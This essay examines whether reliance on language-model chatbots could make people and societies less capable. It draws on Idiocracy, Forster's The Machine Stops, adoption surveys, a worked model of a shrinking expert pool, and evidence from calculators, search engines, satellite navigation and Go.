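# Could Dependence on Language Models Make Societies Less Capable?

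## What the worry claims and what is being delegated

Large language models are programs, trained on very large collections of text, that answer questions and write prose or code on request. Most people use them through chatbots such as ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022. Some teachers, doctors and commentators fear that people who delegate their reading, writing and reasoning to these programs will lose the ability to do such work themselves, or never gain it, and that a whole society could become less capable. They often compare this outcome to the 2006 film comedy *Idiocracy*.

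In Mike Judge's film, the US Army puts its most average soldier, a librarian named Joe Bauers, into hibernation in 2005 and forgets about him. He wakes in 2505. The narrator explains that average intelligence fell over those centuries because clever people put off having children while less clever people had many. An intelligence test now ranks Joe as the cleverest person alive. Farmers water their crops with a sports drink, and nobody can work out why the crops die.

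Sci-fi interfaces' *Report Card*, a designer's review of the film's technology, describes a civilisation that lives off advanced machines nobody alive could have built, because the clever people who invented them died out. Hospital staff are "mere babysitters for a technology that does the work", using an intake screen that is easy to use but teaches them nothing. When Joe persuades the government to irrigate with water, the drink company's share price drops to zero and a computer automatically lays off its workers, who make up half the country.

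Critics dislike the premise. Reverse Shot's *Born Again* ties it to eugenics and the pseudoscience around IQ tests, and measured test scores rose through most of the twentieth century. Frase (2011), in *Idiocracy's Theory of the Future*, made an objection more relevant here, which is that the story does not need the premise. If computers run the productive economy, nobody has an economic reason to teach people how things work, so schooling decays and the same future arrives without any genetic change. The plot somewhat supports Frase, since Joe is no genius and ends the famine because he has learned that plants need water.

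The fear about chatbots is close to Frase's, but it adds lost practice to lost schooling. Kennesaw State University's *Don’t Let AI Make You Dumber* (2025) compares the brain to a muscle and warns that a few generations of people who seldom use theirs could produce the world of the film. Its example is teenagers who learned to drive with satellite navigation and might not find their way home from a few miles away if their phones died. It treats children who never have to solve a problem as a greater concern than adults who get out of practice. Henry Kissinger, the former US secretary of state, and his co-authors voiced a similar fear early on about children who learn with ChatGPT and later become leaders. Gizmodo's *Human brains could atrophy into useless meat mush* likened the future they hinted at to *Idiocracy*.

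The comparison is now so common that some people misremember the film. Spitz (2026), a futurist, describes it as the story of a humanity that hands control to AI systems and becomes stupid by depending on them. In the film, differences in birth rates cause the decline, and the machines only keep people fed. The Nightly, an Australian news site, counted one reference to AI in the film, the automatic layoffs.

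This version of the worry depends on what people can do without a chatbot, not on birth rates, so the timescale is shorter. A change in how people train needs only one generation to take effect, whereas five hundred years is about twenty. Doctors, lawyers and engineers qualify within a decade or so, and a cohort that trained with chatbots could be running hospitals and ministries while its teachers are still alive. The damage is also reversible in principle, since people can relearn a skill and schools can change what they ask of pupils, but only while somebody can still teach the skill or a good enough written record survives.

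### Ability with the machine and without it

Cognitive offloading means using something outside the head, such as a notebook, a calculator or a chatbot, to do part of a mental task. Everybody does it, and *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) stresses that it is not harmful in itself. The paper uses the term "answer offloading" for handing over the work that a task exists to train. A nine-year-old who uses a calculator for addition homework misses the practice the homework was meant to provide. An accountant who uses one to add up a column loses no such practice, because the task is not meant to teach addition, and *Brainrot* (2026) likewise treats the calculator as nearly harmless for adults who already know arithmetic. The incentives favour delegating because it saves effort today, while doing the work oneself brings little immediate reward.

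Two kinds of loss can follow. Deskilling is losing a skill through lack of practice. Never-skilling is failing to acquire a skill because a machine did the work that would have taught it. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* credits both terms to Berzin and Topol, who wrote about medicine and added a third risk, mis-skilling, in which a clinician absorbs the machine's mistakes as sound practice. Deskilling affects experienced people, and some refresher practice may reverse it. Never-skilling occurs mainly during training and is harder to notice because there is no earlier performance to compare with.

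Whether either has happened depends on whether one measures unaided or aided capacity. Unaided capacity is what a person or society can do when the tool is taken away, and aided capacity is what they can do with the tool working. A hypothetical example shows how the two can differ.

Suppose the doctors in a clinic correctly diagnose 80 of every 100 patients on their own and 90 with diagnostic software. Five years later, after using the software every day as it improved, they diagnose 95 correctly with it. When the network fails, they get only 70 right. Their aided capacity has risen by five patients in a hundred, while their unaided capacity has fallen by ten. This loss of skill is deskilling. A colleague who trained during those five years might get 60 right without the software, having never reached 80, which is never-skilling. Nobody in the clinic would notice either one on an ordinary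 day, because patients are getting better diagnoses than ever.

Few studies have measured people's performance both with AI and without it. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) discusses the best-known field study, which measured only performance without AI. After AI assistance became routine in colonoscopy, experienced doctors found adenomas (growths that can turn cancerous) in 22.4% of the examinations they did without it, down from 28.4%. The study followed only nineteen doctors, and critics objected that the patients before and after differed in ways that affect detection. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) cites a wider synthesis by the OECD. Several studies in it found that people did better on a task while they had generative AI, but no better or even worse once they lost access.

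A society's effective capacity, meaning the range of problems it can solve and how well it solves them, also depends on whether we count the machines. Much of the disagreement about chatbots arises because some people include the machines when they judge capacity and others don't.

### How much people delegate

How far any of this could have gone by now depends on how much people hand over. The best recent figures are American. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 adults in February 2026, found that about half use chatbots. *Rising AI Adoption Spurs Workforce Changes* (Kemp) reports how often 23,717 employees surveyed by the polling company Gallup that month used AI in their jobs. Economists also run a quarterly online survey of adults aged 18 to 64 that includes questions about hours, and The FRED Blog's *Does generative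 AI save time at work?* gives its results up to the second quarter of 2026. Pew Research Center's *1 in 3 adults under 50 say they use AI chatbots daily* reports daily use among 34% of people aged 30 to 49 but only 7% of those over 65.

| Measure (United States, 2026) | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Employees who use AI in their job at least a few times a year | 50% | Kemp |
| Adults who use chatbots at all | about half | Gottfried and colleagues |
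| Employed adults who used generative AI for work in the past week | 39.2% | The FRED Blog |
| Employees who use AI a few times a week or more | 28% | Kemp |
| Adults who use chatbots daily | 24% | Pew Research Center |
| Employees who use AI daily in their job | 13% | Kemp |
| Adults who use chatbots almost constantly | 4% | Gottfried and colleagues |
| Working hours in which generative AI assists | 6.3% | The FRED Blog |

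So use is wide but, for most people, still light. Half of employees use AI in the course of a year, but it assists with only about one working hour in sixteen. Some workers use it more than this average. If all the assisted hours belong to the 39.2% who used AI that week, and they work normal hours, then AI assists them for about one hour in six, or a little over six hours of a forty-hour week, which is enough to change what they practise. Use is also growing. Between the third quarter of 2024 and mid-2026, the share of workers who had used generative AI in the past week rose by roughly two fifths, from 28.2%, and the share of assisted hours rose by about half, from 4.1%.

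Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, used four waves of the same quarterly survey to find out which parts of a job people delegate. Workers named their occupation, saw the ten most important tasks that an official database lists for it, ticked the ones they do, and then marked those for which they regularly use generative AI. Data analysis, interpretation and writing were among the tasks marked most often, and manual work and direct dealings with people were among those marked least. Bick and colleagues call adoption "widespread but shallow". More than 20% of workers use the technology in four out of five occupations, but the share does not exceed 70% for any single task. According to Equitable Growth's short summary of the findings, also titled *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026), the share of tasks for which at least half of workers use AI is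 below 3%.

This mildly eases the worry about lost skill, because in nearly every task most workers still do without a chatbot and could in principle teach the others. That may change, since people with longer experience of generative AI use it for more of their tasks. If they do so because they have learned how, as Bick and colleagues suspect, workers will keep using it for more tasks.

How often people use a chatbot doesn't show what they delegate to it. A nurse who describes a patient and asks what to do hands over a judgement, and making a habit of this removes the practice that clinical skill depends on. Asking for the usual dose of a drug doesn't, because it is much like using a reference book. Most of the use recorded in the Pew survey seems to be this kind of lookup. About four in ten adults use chatbots to search for information, and six in ten read the AI summaries that search engines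 now show with their results. A quarter or fewer ask for medical advice, and one in ten seek emotional support.

Uses at work are harder to sort. In the Pew survey, 38% of employed adults use chatbots for tasks at work, which covers both habits. Joyce Hatzidakis, an art teacher, has a chatbot "clean up" her messages to parents (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026), which presumably leaves her to decide what to tell them. But "interpretation", one of the tasks for which AI use is highest, is a judgement on most meanings of the word, and the survey question doesn't distinguish a worker who wants a second opinion from one who accepts the first answer. Conversation logs are also ambiguous. More than 15% of ChatGPT conversations are classified as editing written material, although only 2.4% of workers have jobs that list it as a task. For everyone else, editing is part of a larger task, such as drafting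 a legal document, and the classification doesn't record what the text was for.

Employees' own accounts suggest that they hand over chores more than thinking. Kemp (2026) found in *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* that frequent users spend less time searching and writing, while most notice no change in mental effort. These accounts may be unreliable. In experiments reviewed in *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution*, people who worked with ChatGPT overestimated how well they had done, and they may be no better at judging their own effort.

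Students are the most important group for never-skilling, but these surveys cover them only indirectly. In the Pew figures, 31% of adults aged 18 to 29, the age group that includes most university students, use chatbots daily. Earlier Pew work found that searching for information is a top use among teenagers too. Neither finding distinguishes students who check a date from those who submit an essay the chatbot wrote, and the argument about schooling depends on how many do each.

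### Three answers

People disagree about where this leads, and the disagreement already shows up within single professions. *Reclaiming human clinical reasoning in generative AI-enabled healthcare*, for example, describes how doctors may lose skill or never gain it, but also how their core skill may shift from memorising to checking, and how software may free them for harder cases. There are three main views about where it leads for whole societies.

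One claim is that capacity will shrink. People who stop practising will lose skills, and learners who never practise will not gain them, until too few people can check the machines, repair them or manage without them.

Another view is that language models will change which skills people have, as writing, calculators and search engines did. On this view, people will get worse at some things and better at others, and those who call this a decline will be repeating a mistake people made about the earlier tools.

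Supporters of the third view think people and machines together will gain so much that losing unaided skill matters little. They cite results like those in *From de‐skilling to up‐skilling*, where doctors with AI outperform doctors alone. They would judge a society by what it can do with its machines working.

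## The case that dependence on chatbots shrinks a society's capacity

The fear that machines will make people helpless is older than the computer. In E. M. Forster's 1909 short story *The Machine Stops*, people live underground in separate rooms while a worldwide Machine supplies their air, food, music and conversation. They pass the time giving and attending lectures. One popular lecturer warns the audience against "first-hand ideas" and recommends learning about the French Revolution through ten intermediaries.

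Forster's Machine fails because nobody can maintain it. Everyone who understood the whole of it has died, and although they left full directions, each of their successors has mastered only a part. When gasping sighs begin to spoil the music, listeners complain and then get used to them. Later the Machine stops delivering beds, and the committee in charge of the Mending Apparatus, which repairs everything else, admits that the Apparatus needs repair. Eventually the whole communication system fails, and society collapses with it.

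Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, calls this kind of decline enfeeblement, meaning the long-run loss of human ability and drive that comes from letting machines run a civilisation. Rousse (2026), in *Care, Human Enfeeblement, and the Existential Implications of AGI*, quotes Russell's 2019 description of people as "passengers on a cruise ship run by machines". Russell (2022), in *If We Succeed*, cites Forster's story, but in his version the problem can arise without the machines breaking down. He raises it only after assuming, for the sake of argument, that engineers have learned to build machines that do what people want.

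Russell's explanation, like Frase's, is about incentives. In 80,000 Hours' podcast interview *The flaws that make today's AI architecture unsafe*, Russell estimates that people have spent about a trillion person-years learning to be competent, because things would fall apart otherwise. On this view, grades and Nobel prizes exist mostly because society needs skilled people, and once machines meet that need, the habit of rewarding learning could fade very quickly, though the speed is speculative. Plenty of people learn the piano without expecting to earn a living from it, but it is less clear that anyone would study drainage or tax law for pleasure.

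Dan Hendrycks of the nonprofit Center for AI Safety and two co-authors used the same term in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), but put more stress on competition between firms. Their fictional scenario starts with people delegating emails to AIs. The AIs do this so well that companies give them whole departments, and rivals have to follow. Business then speeds up until people can't keep pace, which gives them a reason to hand over still more. By the end, people have little reason to learn anything and can no longer look after themselves.

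In *Brainrot*, two University of Copenhagen researchers apply the worry to present-day chatbots and argue that the AI safety field has overlooked it. They searched the titles and abstracts of papers at leading AI conferences by keyword. Of about 18,000 papers from 2025, they found ten on threats to cognition or mental health and none on deskilling. A keyword search misses papers that use other words, but even if this one missed nine in ten relevant papers, well under 1% of the total would deal with these threats. The researchers pair deskilling with addiction. Addiction matters here because someone who can't stop using a chatbot can't simply decide to practise more. Addiction to generative AI is not yet a formal diagnosis, and there is little data on how common it is.

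### The argument in five steps

Put together, the reasoning runs roughly as follows.

1. People practise less, because a chatbot does work they would otherwise have done themselves. This matters only if they hand over the judgement and composition that exercise a skill, and don't spend the time they save on other demanding work. Since AI assists with only about 6% of American working hours, practice can't have fallen much yet for most workers, and the argument relies on that share continuing to grow.

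2. They lose skills or never learn them. For this to happen, the skill has to depend on the practice that has gone, and the chatbot has to teach less than it displaces, which experiments on individuals can test. Deskilling could turn out to be minor without sinking the argument. If experienced workers keep their skills for decades, never-skilling alone would still do the damage, but only as fast as older people retire.

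3. Fewer people become experts. A fall in average skill doesn't guarantee this, since the keenest learners may go on practising whatever everyone else does. Either the loss reaches them too, or employers stop giving beginners the work they learn from. If employers do that, expertise could dwindle even if using a chatbot did no harm to anybody's memory or reasoning.

4. People add less to shared knowledge. Denton, Davani and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI*, describe the mechanism, which other researchers have modelled mathematically. Much broadly useful knowledge is a by-product of people working things out, so those who get their answers on demand may leave less behind for others. Machines must also fail to make up the shortfall, which is hard to square with the expectation of Hendrycks and his co-authors that AI will automate more and more research. But the argument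 can do without this step. Knowledge could keep growing while fewer people understand it.

5. Too few people remain who can check, repair or replace the machines. Denton and colleagues point out that supervising AI takes the same expertise that relying on it may erode. For this to become a shortage, the number of capable people has to fall below the number a society needs, machines have to be unable to check and repair one another well enough, and there has to be too little time to train replacements.

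The argument depends most on the fifth step. Without it, people end up weaker on their own, but a society with working machines can still solve as many problems as before. Forster includes this step by having the repair system fail in his story. Russell doesn't need it, because he mainly fears the loss of autonomy and purpose, which could happen even if the machines ran perfectly. Someone could therefore accept Russell's whole account of enfeeblement and still deny that society's aided capacity will fall.

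The argument has five uncertain steps. If each had an 80% chance of holding, independently of the others, all five would hold about one time in three. That estimate is probably too low. Dropping the step about shared knowledge raises it to 41%. The remaining steps are also not independent, since a society that delegates enough to lose its skills is more likely to run short of experts.

Even if people noticed the decline, they might be unable to turn back. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) distinguishes the right to withdraw a task from AI from the practical ability to do so. A hospital might have the legal authority and the physical switch to turn off its diagnostic software, yet be unable to use either because its staff can't work without the software. Accounts of gradual disempowerment describe the same loss of practical control, in which people slowly lose influence over institutions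 that AI runs. Retained expertise and tested fallback systems would make turning back easier.

*The enrichment paradox* (2026) goes further, with a mathematical model in which unused abilities fade and, once close to zero, take longer to rebuild than any institution plans ahead. This seems too pessimistic for whole societies. Every child starts with almost no ability to read or do algebra, and most learn both within about fifteen years because somebody teaches them. Recovery would be very slow without teachers, but a society that kept even a few people able to teach each subject would be much better off than the model implies.

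### How a small loss thins out the experts

People who hold this view can concede that chatbots will make the average person only slightly less able, because a small drop in the average can make the number of highly able people much smaller.

About 2.3% of people have abilities more than two standard deviations (SD, a measure of how spread out people's abilities are) above average. Treat them as the pool from which experts come. Suppose, using invented numbers, that everyone who starts work from now on has 0.3 SD less unaided ability than earlier entrants had, and that working lives last 40 years. After ten years, the new cohorts make up a quarter of the workforce, so the average has fallen by a quarter of 0.3, or 0.075 SD. After forty years, they make up the whole workforce, and the average has fallen by the full 0.3 SD.

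| Years after the change | Workforce average | Share above the old +2 SD mark | Number per million workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2.3% | 22,800 |
| 10 | −0.075 SD | 2.0% | 19,700 |
| 20 | −0.15 SD | 1.7% | 16,700 |
| 40 | −0.30 SD | 1.1% | 10,700 |

So a drop of less than a third of a standard deviation in the average shrinks the pool of potential experts by more than half. The old mark is now 2.3 SD above the new average, where a normal distribution thins out quickly. The rarer the ability, the larger the proportional loss. The number of people above the old +3 SD mark falls from about 1,350 per million to about 480.

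The early stage would be easy to miss, because 0.075 SD is about one point on an intelligence test. In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), Andrew Critch and David Krueger proposed, as a safeguard, that societies agree on measures such as literacy, numeracy, attention span and working memory and keep tracking them. They worried in particular that people with weakened judgement would mismanage dangerous technologies inherited from earlier generations.

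The calculation assumes that ability follows a normal distribution with an unchanged spread, that the drop is equal for everyone affected, that cohorts are the same size, and that older workers lose no ability. It also assumes that the drop happens only once, so people who start work in year 30 are no less able than those who start in year one. The equal drop is the assumption most likely to be wrong. If the most able students keep practising and only the others delegate, the average still falls but the number of experts hardly changes. If the most able students delegate most because they get the most out of a chatbot, the number of experts falls faster than the table shows.

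A smaller pool also doesn't always mean a shortage. A country that needs 1,000 power-grid engineers per million workers could still find them among 10,700 able people if enough of them chose that work and received training. The risk is greater in fields that already struggle to recruit.

### Why sensible choices could leave everyone worse off

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes enfeeblement as the accumulation of many small decisions to delegate, each rational for the person who makes it. Together, these decisions can still make a society less capable, because part of the benefit of learning something goes to other people.

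Suppose, again with invented numbers, that learning a subject properly takes someone 10 units of effort. Before chatbots, they gained 12 units of benefit from learning it, because they couldn't do their job otherwise, so they learned it. Everyone else gained another 8 from having someone who could spot mistakes. Now a chatbot does most of the job, so the person would gain only 6 and reasonably decides not to learn the subject. If everyone else would still gain 8, society gives up 14 units of benefit to save 10 of effort.

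Much of the dispute is about the size of that 8. If chatbots become so reliable that a person who can catch their mistakes is worth less than 4 units to others, not learning that skill is the right choice for everyone. Those who fear enfeeblement think the figure will stay high, partly because it includes the skill's value in rare emergencies, which people forget about when they decide what to study.

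Convenience affects what companies build as well as what users choose. Russell imagines machines that hold back on their own initiative so that people keep up their strength, much as a parent eventually refuses to tie a child's shoelaces. But "exertion is tiring", he writes, and people may prefer to design machines that help a little more than is good for them. Denton and colleagues, who work at Google, see the same short-sightedness in how developers train today's chatbots, relying heavily on users' immediate ratings of responses. People tend to like answers that save them effort, and ratings given immediately can't measure the loss of a skill over years.

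Competition then makes it hard to avoid using AI. Hendrycks and his co-authors compare a company that refuses AI to a clothing maker that kept manual looms when its rivals had industrial ones. Workers face similar pressure. *What if AI systems weren't chatbots?* (Ghosh, Narayanan Venkit and colleagues, 2026) argues that pressure from employers and markets is making chatbot use less and less of a choice. Once managers expect the speed and volume of work that AI allows, someone who drafts reports without it to stay in practice will look slow.

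*Brainrot* argues that companies selling chatbots have little reason to correct any of this, because encouraging people to use a product less goes against their commercial interests. The law pushes companies to deal with hate speech and illegal content, which they can also detect in a single exchange. Deskilling shows up only across many conversations, if at all, so it is harder to measure and easier to put off addressing. The paper adds that academics tend to follow the industry's priorities. It does not test these explanations for the neglect.

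### Why chatbots might differ from earlier tools

Anyone who argues that chatbots will make societies less capable has to explain why calculators didn't. The main answer is that a calculator leaves the user to decide which sum to do and what the result means, while a chatbot can do that reasoning too. Ghosh and colleagues extend the contrast to spreadsheets, which require users to write out their assumptions as formulas, and search engines, which return sources that users have to compare. A chatbot returns a finished answer, so users can skip the thinking they used to do in the intermediate steps.

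This describes the easiest way to use a chatbot, but a student can also ask for hints, or write a draft first and request criticism. Ghosh and colleagues reply that challenging an answer or looking for alternatives puts the work back on the user, and people who use a chatbot to save effort may not want to do it.

Chatbots also cover far more subjects than calculators. When calculators took over long division, pupils still had to construct arguments in history and write essays in English, so they kept practising how to reason and compose. A chatbot can do all three. *The AI Risk Spectrum* extends the concern beyond school, suggesting that people who consult AI about their money, careers and relationships may lose the ability to recognise when its advice doesn't suit them, which would make them worse at deciding when to rely on it.

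Chatbots also differ from calculators in that the questions people ask them usually have no single right answer. It does no harm if every calculator gives the same result for a sum. Ghosh and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers asked language models from several developers for a metaphor about time, and all gave one of two answers. If many people let such models write for them, a society could have fewer distinct ideas to choose from, even if each person's writing improved.

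Rousse thinks the larger loss would be in people's capacity to care about things, and treats caring as a set of skills that need practice. One such skill is turning a vague sense that something is wrong into words that other people can act on. A parent who is uneasy about a child's school and has a chatbot write the complaint may never work out what the problem is. If Rousse is right, lost skills would be harder to recover, because people would care less about relearning them. The argument is philosophical and includes no measurements, so it doesn't show how common this would be.

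## The case from calculators, search engines and earlier tools

For about 2,400 years, people have predicted that new tools will weaken the mind. The best-known early version is in Plato's dialogue *Phaedrus*, where Socrates tells a story about the invention of writing. The Egyptian god Theuth recommends letters to King Thamus as a way to make people wiser and improve their memories. Thamus predicts instead that people who rely on writing will stop exercising their memory, and that those who read widely without a teacher will seem to know a lot while understanding little.

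So Thamus fears both deskilling, since memories will weaken from disuse, and never-skilling, since readers won't gain the understanding they appear to have. Socrates adds that a text can't answer questions, because its words stay the same however often a reader asks what they mean. He still thinks notes are useful as reminders to someone who already knows the subject.

Thamus may have been right about memory. Few people today could recite a long epic, although nobody measured how many could before writing spread. But writing let people store and compare far more than anyone could remember, and it's hard to argue that literate societies can solve fewer problems than illiterate ones. Frankel (2025) adds in *AI may blunt our thinking skills* that writing things down seems to help people remember them.

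The printing press, the telephone and the internet provoked much the same fear as writing did. Kallel and El Louadi (2026) argue in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* that people and institutions adapted each time and the predicted decline didn't happen. On their argument, this history is a reason to start out more sceptical of new predictions of this kind.

### Calculators

Calculators are the best test of the argument because researchers compared pupils who used them with pupils who didn't, and often tested both groups without them. Many Americans also blamed calculators for a "dumbing down" of school mathematics, and some wanted to ban them from elementary schools, according to a contributor to a National Council of Teachers of Mathematics publication.

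Two meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies on a common scale, cover most of this research. Hembree's *Model for meta-analysis of research in education* (1984) combined 529 results from 79 reports. Each study compared pupils who used calculators with pupils who learned the same material without them. Hembree published the findings with his supervisor, Donald Dessart, in 1986. Ellington's *Effects of hand-held calculators on precollege students in mathematics classes* (2000) did the same for research from 1984 onwards, and the 2003 journal version covers 54 studies.

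Hodgen, Foster and colleagues (2018) compare the two in *Improving Mathematics in Key Stages Two and Three*. The figures below are differences measured in standard deviations, and a positive number means the pupils who used calculators did better.

| Outcome | Hembree and Dessart (1986) | Ellington (2003) |
|---|---|---|
| Computation, no calculator in the test | +0.14 | −0.02 |
| Computation, calculator in the test | +0.64 | +0.41 |
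| Problem solving | +0.20 | +0.22 |
| Attitude to mathematics | +0.19 | +0.20 |

The top row matters most to the dispute about chatbots because it shows how well pupils work without a calculator. In the older studies, the average pupil who had learned with a calculator did better in pencil-and-paper work than about 55% of those who hadn't. In the newer studies, the two groups were practically equal. Margondai and colleagues cite both meta-analyses as evidence that calculators improved pupils' skills. That is a fair reading for problem solving, but the better-quality analysis suggests that calculators neither helped nor harmed pupils' ability to compute without them.

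The exception is fourth-graders, who are nine or ten years old. In seven studies, those who used calculators scored 0.15 SD lower when tested without them, which puts the average user below about 56% of non-users. Hembree concluded that sustained use at that age appears to damage basic skills. Seven studies aren't many, and Ellington found no effect on the unaided computation of average pupils across all grades up to the eighth. But the exception makes sense if fourth-graders are still learning the procedures that a calculator replaces.

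International data show a similar difference by age. In the 2007 round of TIMSS, a survey that compares pupils' mathematics across countries, pupils in the equivalent of English Year 5 (fourth grade) did worse in countries that left calculators unrestricted than in countries that restricted or banned them. By Year 9, pupils did better in countries with unrestricted use than in countries with a ban. Countries differ in many other ways, so this only weakly supports the idea that age matters.

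How teachers use calculators also seems to matter. Between 1985 and 1989, some English primary schools taught a "calculator-aware" curriculum. Children could use calculators throughout, but teachers also taught them to calculate in their heads by breaking numbers into parts, and expected them to judge when to use a calculator. Kenneth Ruthven later compared pupils from these schools with pupils from ordinary ones and found that the calculator-aware group understood arithmetic better, were more fluent at it and used calculators less. The advantage may not have lasted, since Cambridge Mathematics (2017) describes no clear overall long-term effect on the project's pupils. An Australian project reported that children with long experience of calculators better understood number concepts, especially place value.

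None of this reassured the British government, which banned calculators from the national tests English pupils take at the end of primary school. NFER's *Subtracting calculators from maths tests doesn’t add up* records that the minister responsible, Elizabeth Truss, hoped to "reduce the dependency on them in the classroom for the most basic sums".

The calculator studies have two large limitations as a guide to chatbots. Most of Ellington's studies tested pupils immediately after the lessons, and too few tested them again later to show whether the skills lasted. Neither meta-analysis covers adults who learned long division and then didn't use it for twenty years. The studies also added calculators to ordinary lessons. Pupils in both groups were still taught arithmetic, so the results can't show what would happen if schools stopped teaching it.

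### What happened to written arithmetic in the Netherlands

National surveys can detect slower changes than classroom experiments can. The Netherlands tested pupils near the end of primary school in 1987, 1992, 1997 and 2004. Over that period, pupils improved at estimation and number sense but got worse at multiplying and dividing larger numbers, and the decline sped up. Experts wanted 70 to 75% of pupils to reach the level they had defined as sufficient for each topic, and pupils fell furthest short of this target in complex written arithmetic.

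Fagginger Auer (2016) found that fewer pupils wrote out their calculations for problems such as 544 ÷ 34 and more tried to do everything in their heads, which led to more mistakes. This is a more direct cause than calculators, even though people most often use calculators for these sums. Dutch schools had also changed their teaching over these years, putting more weight on estimation and informal methods and less on standard written procedures. That change would produce the same pattern of gains and losses even in a country without calculators.

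Calculators could still have contributed indirectly, because cheap machines made written division seem less important to curriculum designers. The surveys can't separate that influence from the teaching reform, because every pupil was exposed to both. They show that a country can lose much of one skill within a generation while getting better at related ones.

The loss also seems reversible. *Training Can Increase Students' Choices for Written Solution Strategies and Performance* (Fagginger Auer, Hickendorff and van Putten, 2018) found that training could get pupils to write out more of their division and solve more problems correctly. But the training depended on having people who still knew the written method and wanted to teach it.

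### Search engines and memory

Search engines take over a different job, remembering facts. The best-known research on their effects is a 2011 paper by Betsy Sparrow, Jenny Liu and Daniel Wegner. In one experiment, people typed trivia statements into a computer. Half believed the computer would save the statements, and half believed it would erase them. Those who expected the computer to save the statements remembered fewer of them, whether or not the researchers had asked them to try to remember. In another experiment, people recalled which folder held a statement better than they recalled the statement itself.

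The paper has a poor reputation because one of its experiments failed to replicate in 2018, when a team led by Colin Camerer repeated 21 social science experiments from *Nature* and *Science*. It was one of eight that failed. Margondai and colleagues therefore decline to treat the paper as evidence. That seems slightly too harsh, because the failed experiment tested whether hard questions make people think of computers, not whether people forget what they expect to look up. The measure was how slowly people named the colour of computer-related words.

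Later work on that question is more favourable to Sparrow and her colleagues. Schooler and Storm (2021) found that people remember saved information less well than deleted information, provided they regard the saving process as reliable. Storm and Stone (2015) also found a benefit to saving, as people who saved one list of words before studying another remembered more of the second, presumably because they no longer had to keep the first in mind. In a 2024 meta-analysis of research on heavy internet searching, Gong and Yang reported that people who already knew more were less prone to the memory effect.

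The same thing happens with simpler tools. Frankel describes a 2018 study in which museum visitors who photographed objects remembered less about what they had seen. The psychologist Lauren Richmond gives the example of someone who writes a shopping list, leaves it at home, and is worse off than if they had planned to remember the items. Offloading can also leave people open to manipulation. In a 2019 experiment, researchers let volunteers type out a list of words to help them remember it, then secretly added a word to the list. The volunteers were highly confident that the extra word had been there from the start.

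These are small losses of particular facts. None of the experiments tested whether people became worse at remembering in general. Margondai and colleagues also cite a large meta-analysis in which older adults who used more technology had a lower risk of cognitive impairment. That finding is hard to reconcile with general mental decline, though it doesn't establish that the technology helped.

### Satellite navigation

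The evidence of lost skill is more worrying for satellite navigation, although it comes from few people. Louisa Dahmani and Véronique Bohbot (2020) asked 50 regular drivers how much they had used GPS over their lives, then had them find their way through virtual environments without it. Heavier users had worse spatial memory. Three years later the researchers retested 13 of the drivers. Those who had used GPS more in the meantime showed a steeper decline in spatial memory that depends on the hippocampus, a part of the brain involved in navigation.

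An obvious objection is that people with a poor sense of direction buy more navigation devices. Dahmani and Bohbot found that the heavier users had not thought their sense of direction was worse to begin with. But people can misjudge their own abilities, and the follow-up group had only 13 people. In a group that small, even a fairly strong correlation of 0.6 would be compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0.07 to 0.87. The study gives some reason to think that using GPS weakens navigation skills, but it provides almost no reliable evidence of how much.

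If the effect is real, it has made little visible difference to what societies can do. People get to unfamiliar places more easily than before, as long as their phones work. The philosopher Andy Clark, who has argued since the 1990s that tools such as notebooks can be part of a person's mind, considers such extension neither good nor bad in itself. But Frankel reports that Clark worries that people who extend their minds into online services will be vulnerable when a power cut or cyberattack takes those services offline.

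### Chess and Go

In chess and Go, machines overtook the best humans completely, and human play got better. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, and Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest Go players in history, in 2016. Anyone with a laptop can now consult a program that would beat the world champion.

Minkyu Shin and colleagues (2023) studied more than 5.8 million moves that professional Go players made between 1950 and 2021, using a strong Go program to judge each one. Once superhuman programs appeared, the players' decisions improved markedly. They also tried more new moves, and a larger share of those moves were good. Some of this improvement is probably memorisation, since other researchers have found the largest gains in the opening, where players can learn a program's moves by heart. But the players made all these moves without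 a computer's help, so their unaided ability had improved.

Chess players benefited from training with machines even earlier. Fabian Gaessler and Henning Piezunka (2023) studied the spread of early chess computers and found that the computers helped players improve, particularly those who had few good human opponents to practise against. But players who trained with computers didn't learn to exploit the mistakes that humans typically make.

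Chess and Go are probably the most encouraging cases for people who expect chatbots to leave human ability intact, but their players have an unusual reason to stay good. Tournaments ban computer help, so players who can't find strong moves on their own lose. Programs also give them fast and very accurate feedback on every move they try. An office worker who drafts reports with a chatbot has neither that incentive nor that feedback. The employer wants a good report and seldom checks whether the worker could have written it alone.

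AI also discouraged at least one top Go player. Lee Sedol retired in 2019 and said AI was part of the reason, because he could no longer be the best even if he became the top human player. This is only one retirement, and professional Go has continued, but it is a mild example of Stuart Russell's fear that people will stop striving once machines do something better.

### How much weight the past alarms can bear

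A long run of false alarms should make people more sceptical of the next one, but by less than it might seem. Kallel and El Louadi mention alarms about writing, printing, the telephone, calculators and the internet. If all five were false and chatbots are a similar case, Laplace's rule of succession, a standard way to estimate the chance of something that hasn't happened yet, puts the probability that the sixth alarm is justified at (0 + 1)/(5 + 2), or about 14%. Adding satellite navigation as a case where the warning came true raises the estimate to (1 + 1)/(6 + 2), or 25%. Five or six cases are too few for a precise estimate, but a one-in-seven chance of a society losing much of its ability would be worth taking seriously.

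Whether navigation belongs on the list depends on what critics predicted. A prediction that drivers would get worse at finding their way may have been right, but there is no sign that people became generally less intelligent. Test scores rose through most of the century in which telephones and calculators spread. Schooling also expanded over that period and would have raised scores anyway, so some loss could have gone unnoticed.

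The alarms people remember may also not be a fair sample. A warning that turned out to be wrong makes a good story, which is why *Phaedrus* has become a standard reference. When a warning comes true for some narrow skill, people usually stop thinking of it as a warning. Hardly anyone extracts square roots by hand any more, but people rarely count this as a warning that came true. Those who judge whether the loss mattered never had the skill, so they may underrate it, though they may equally be right that it wasn't worth keeping.

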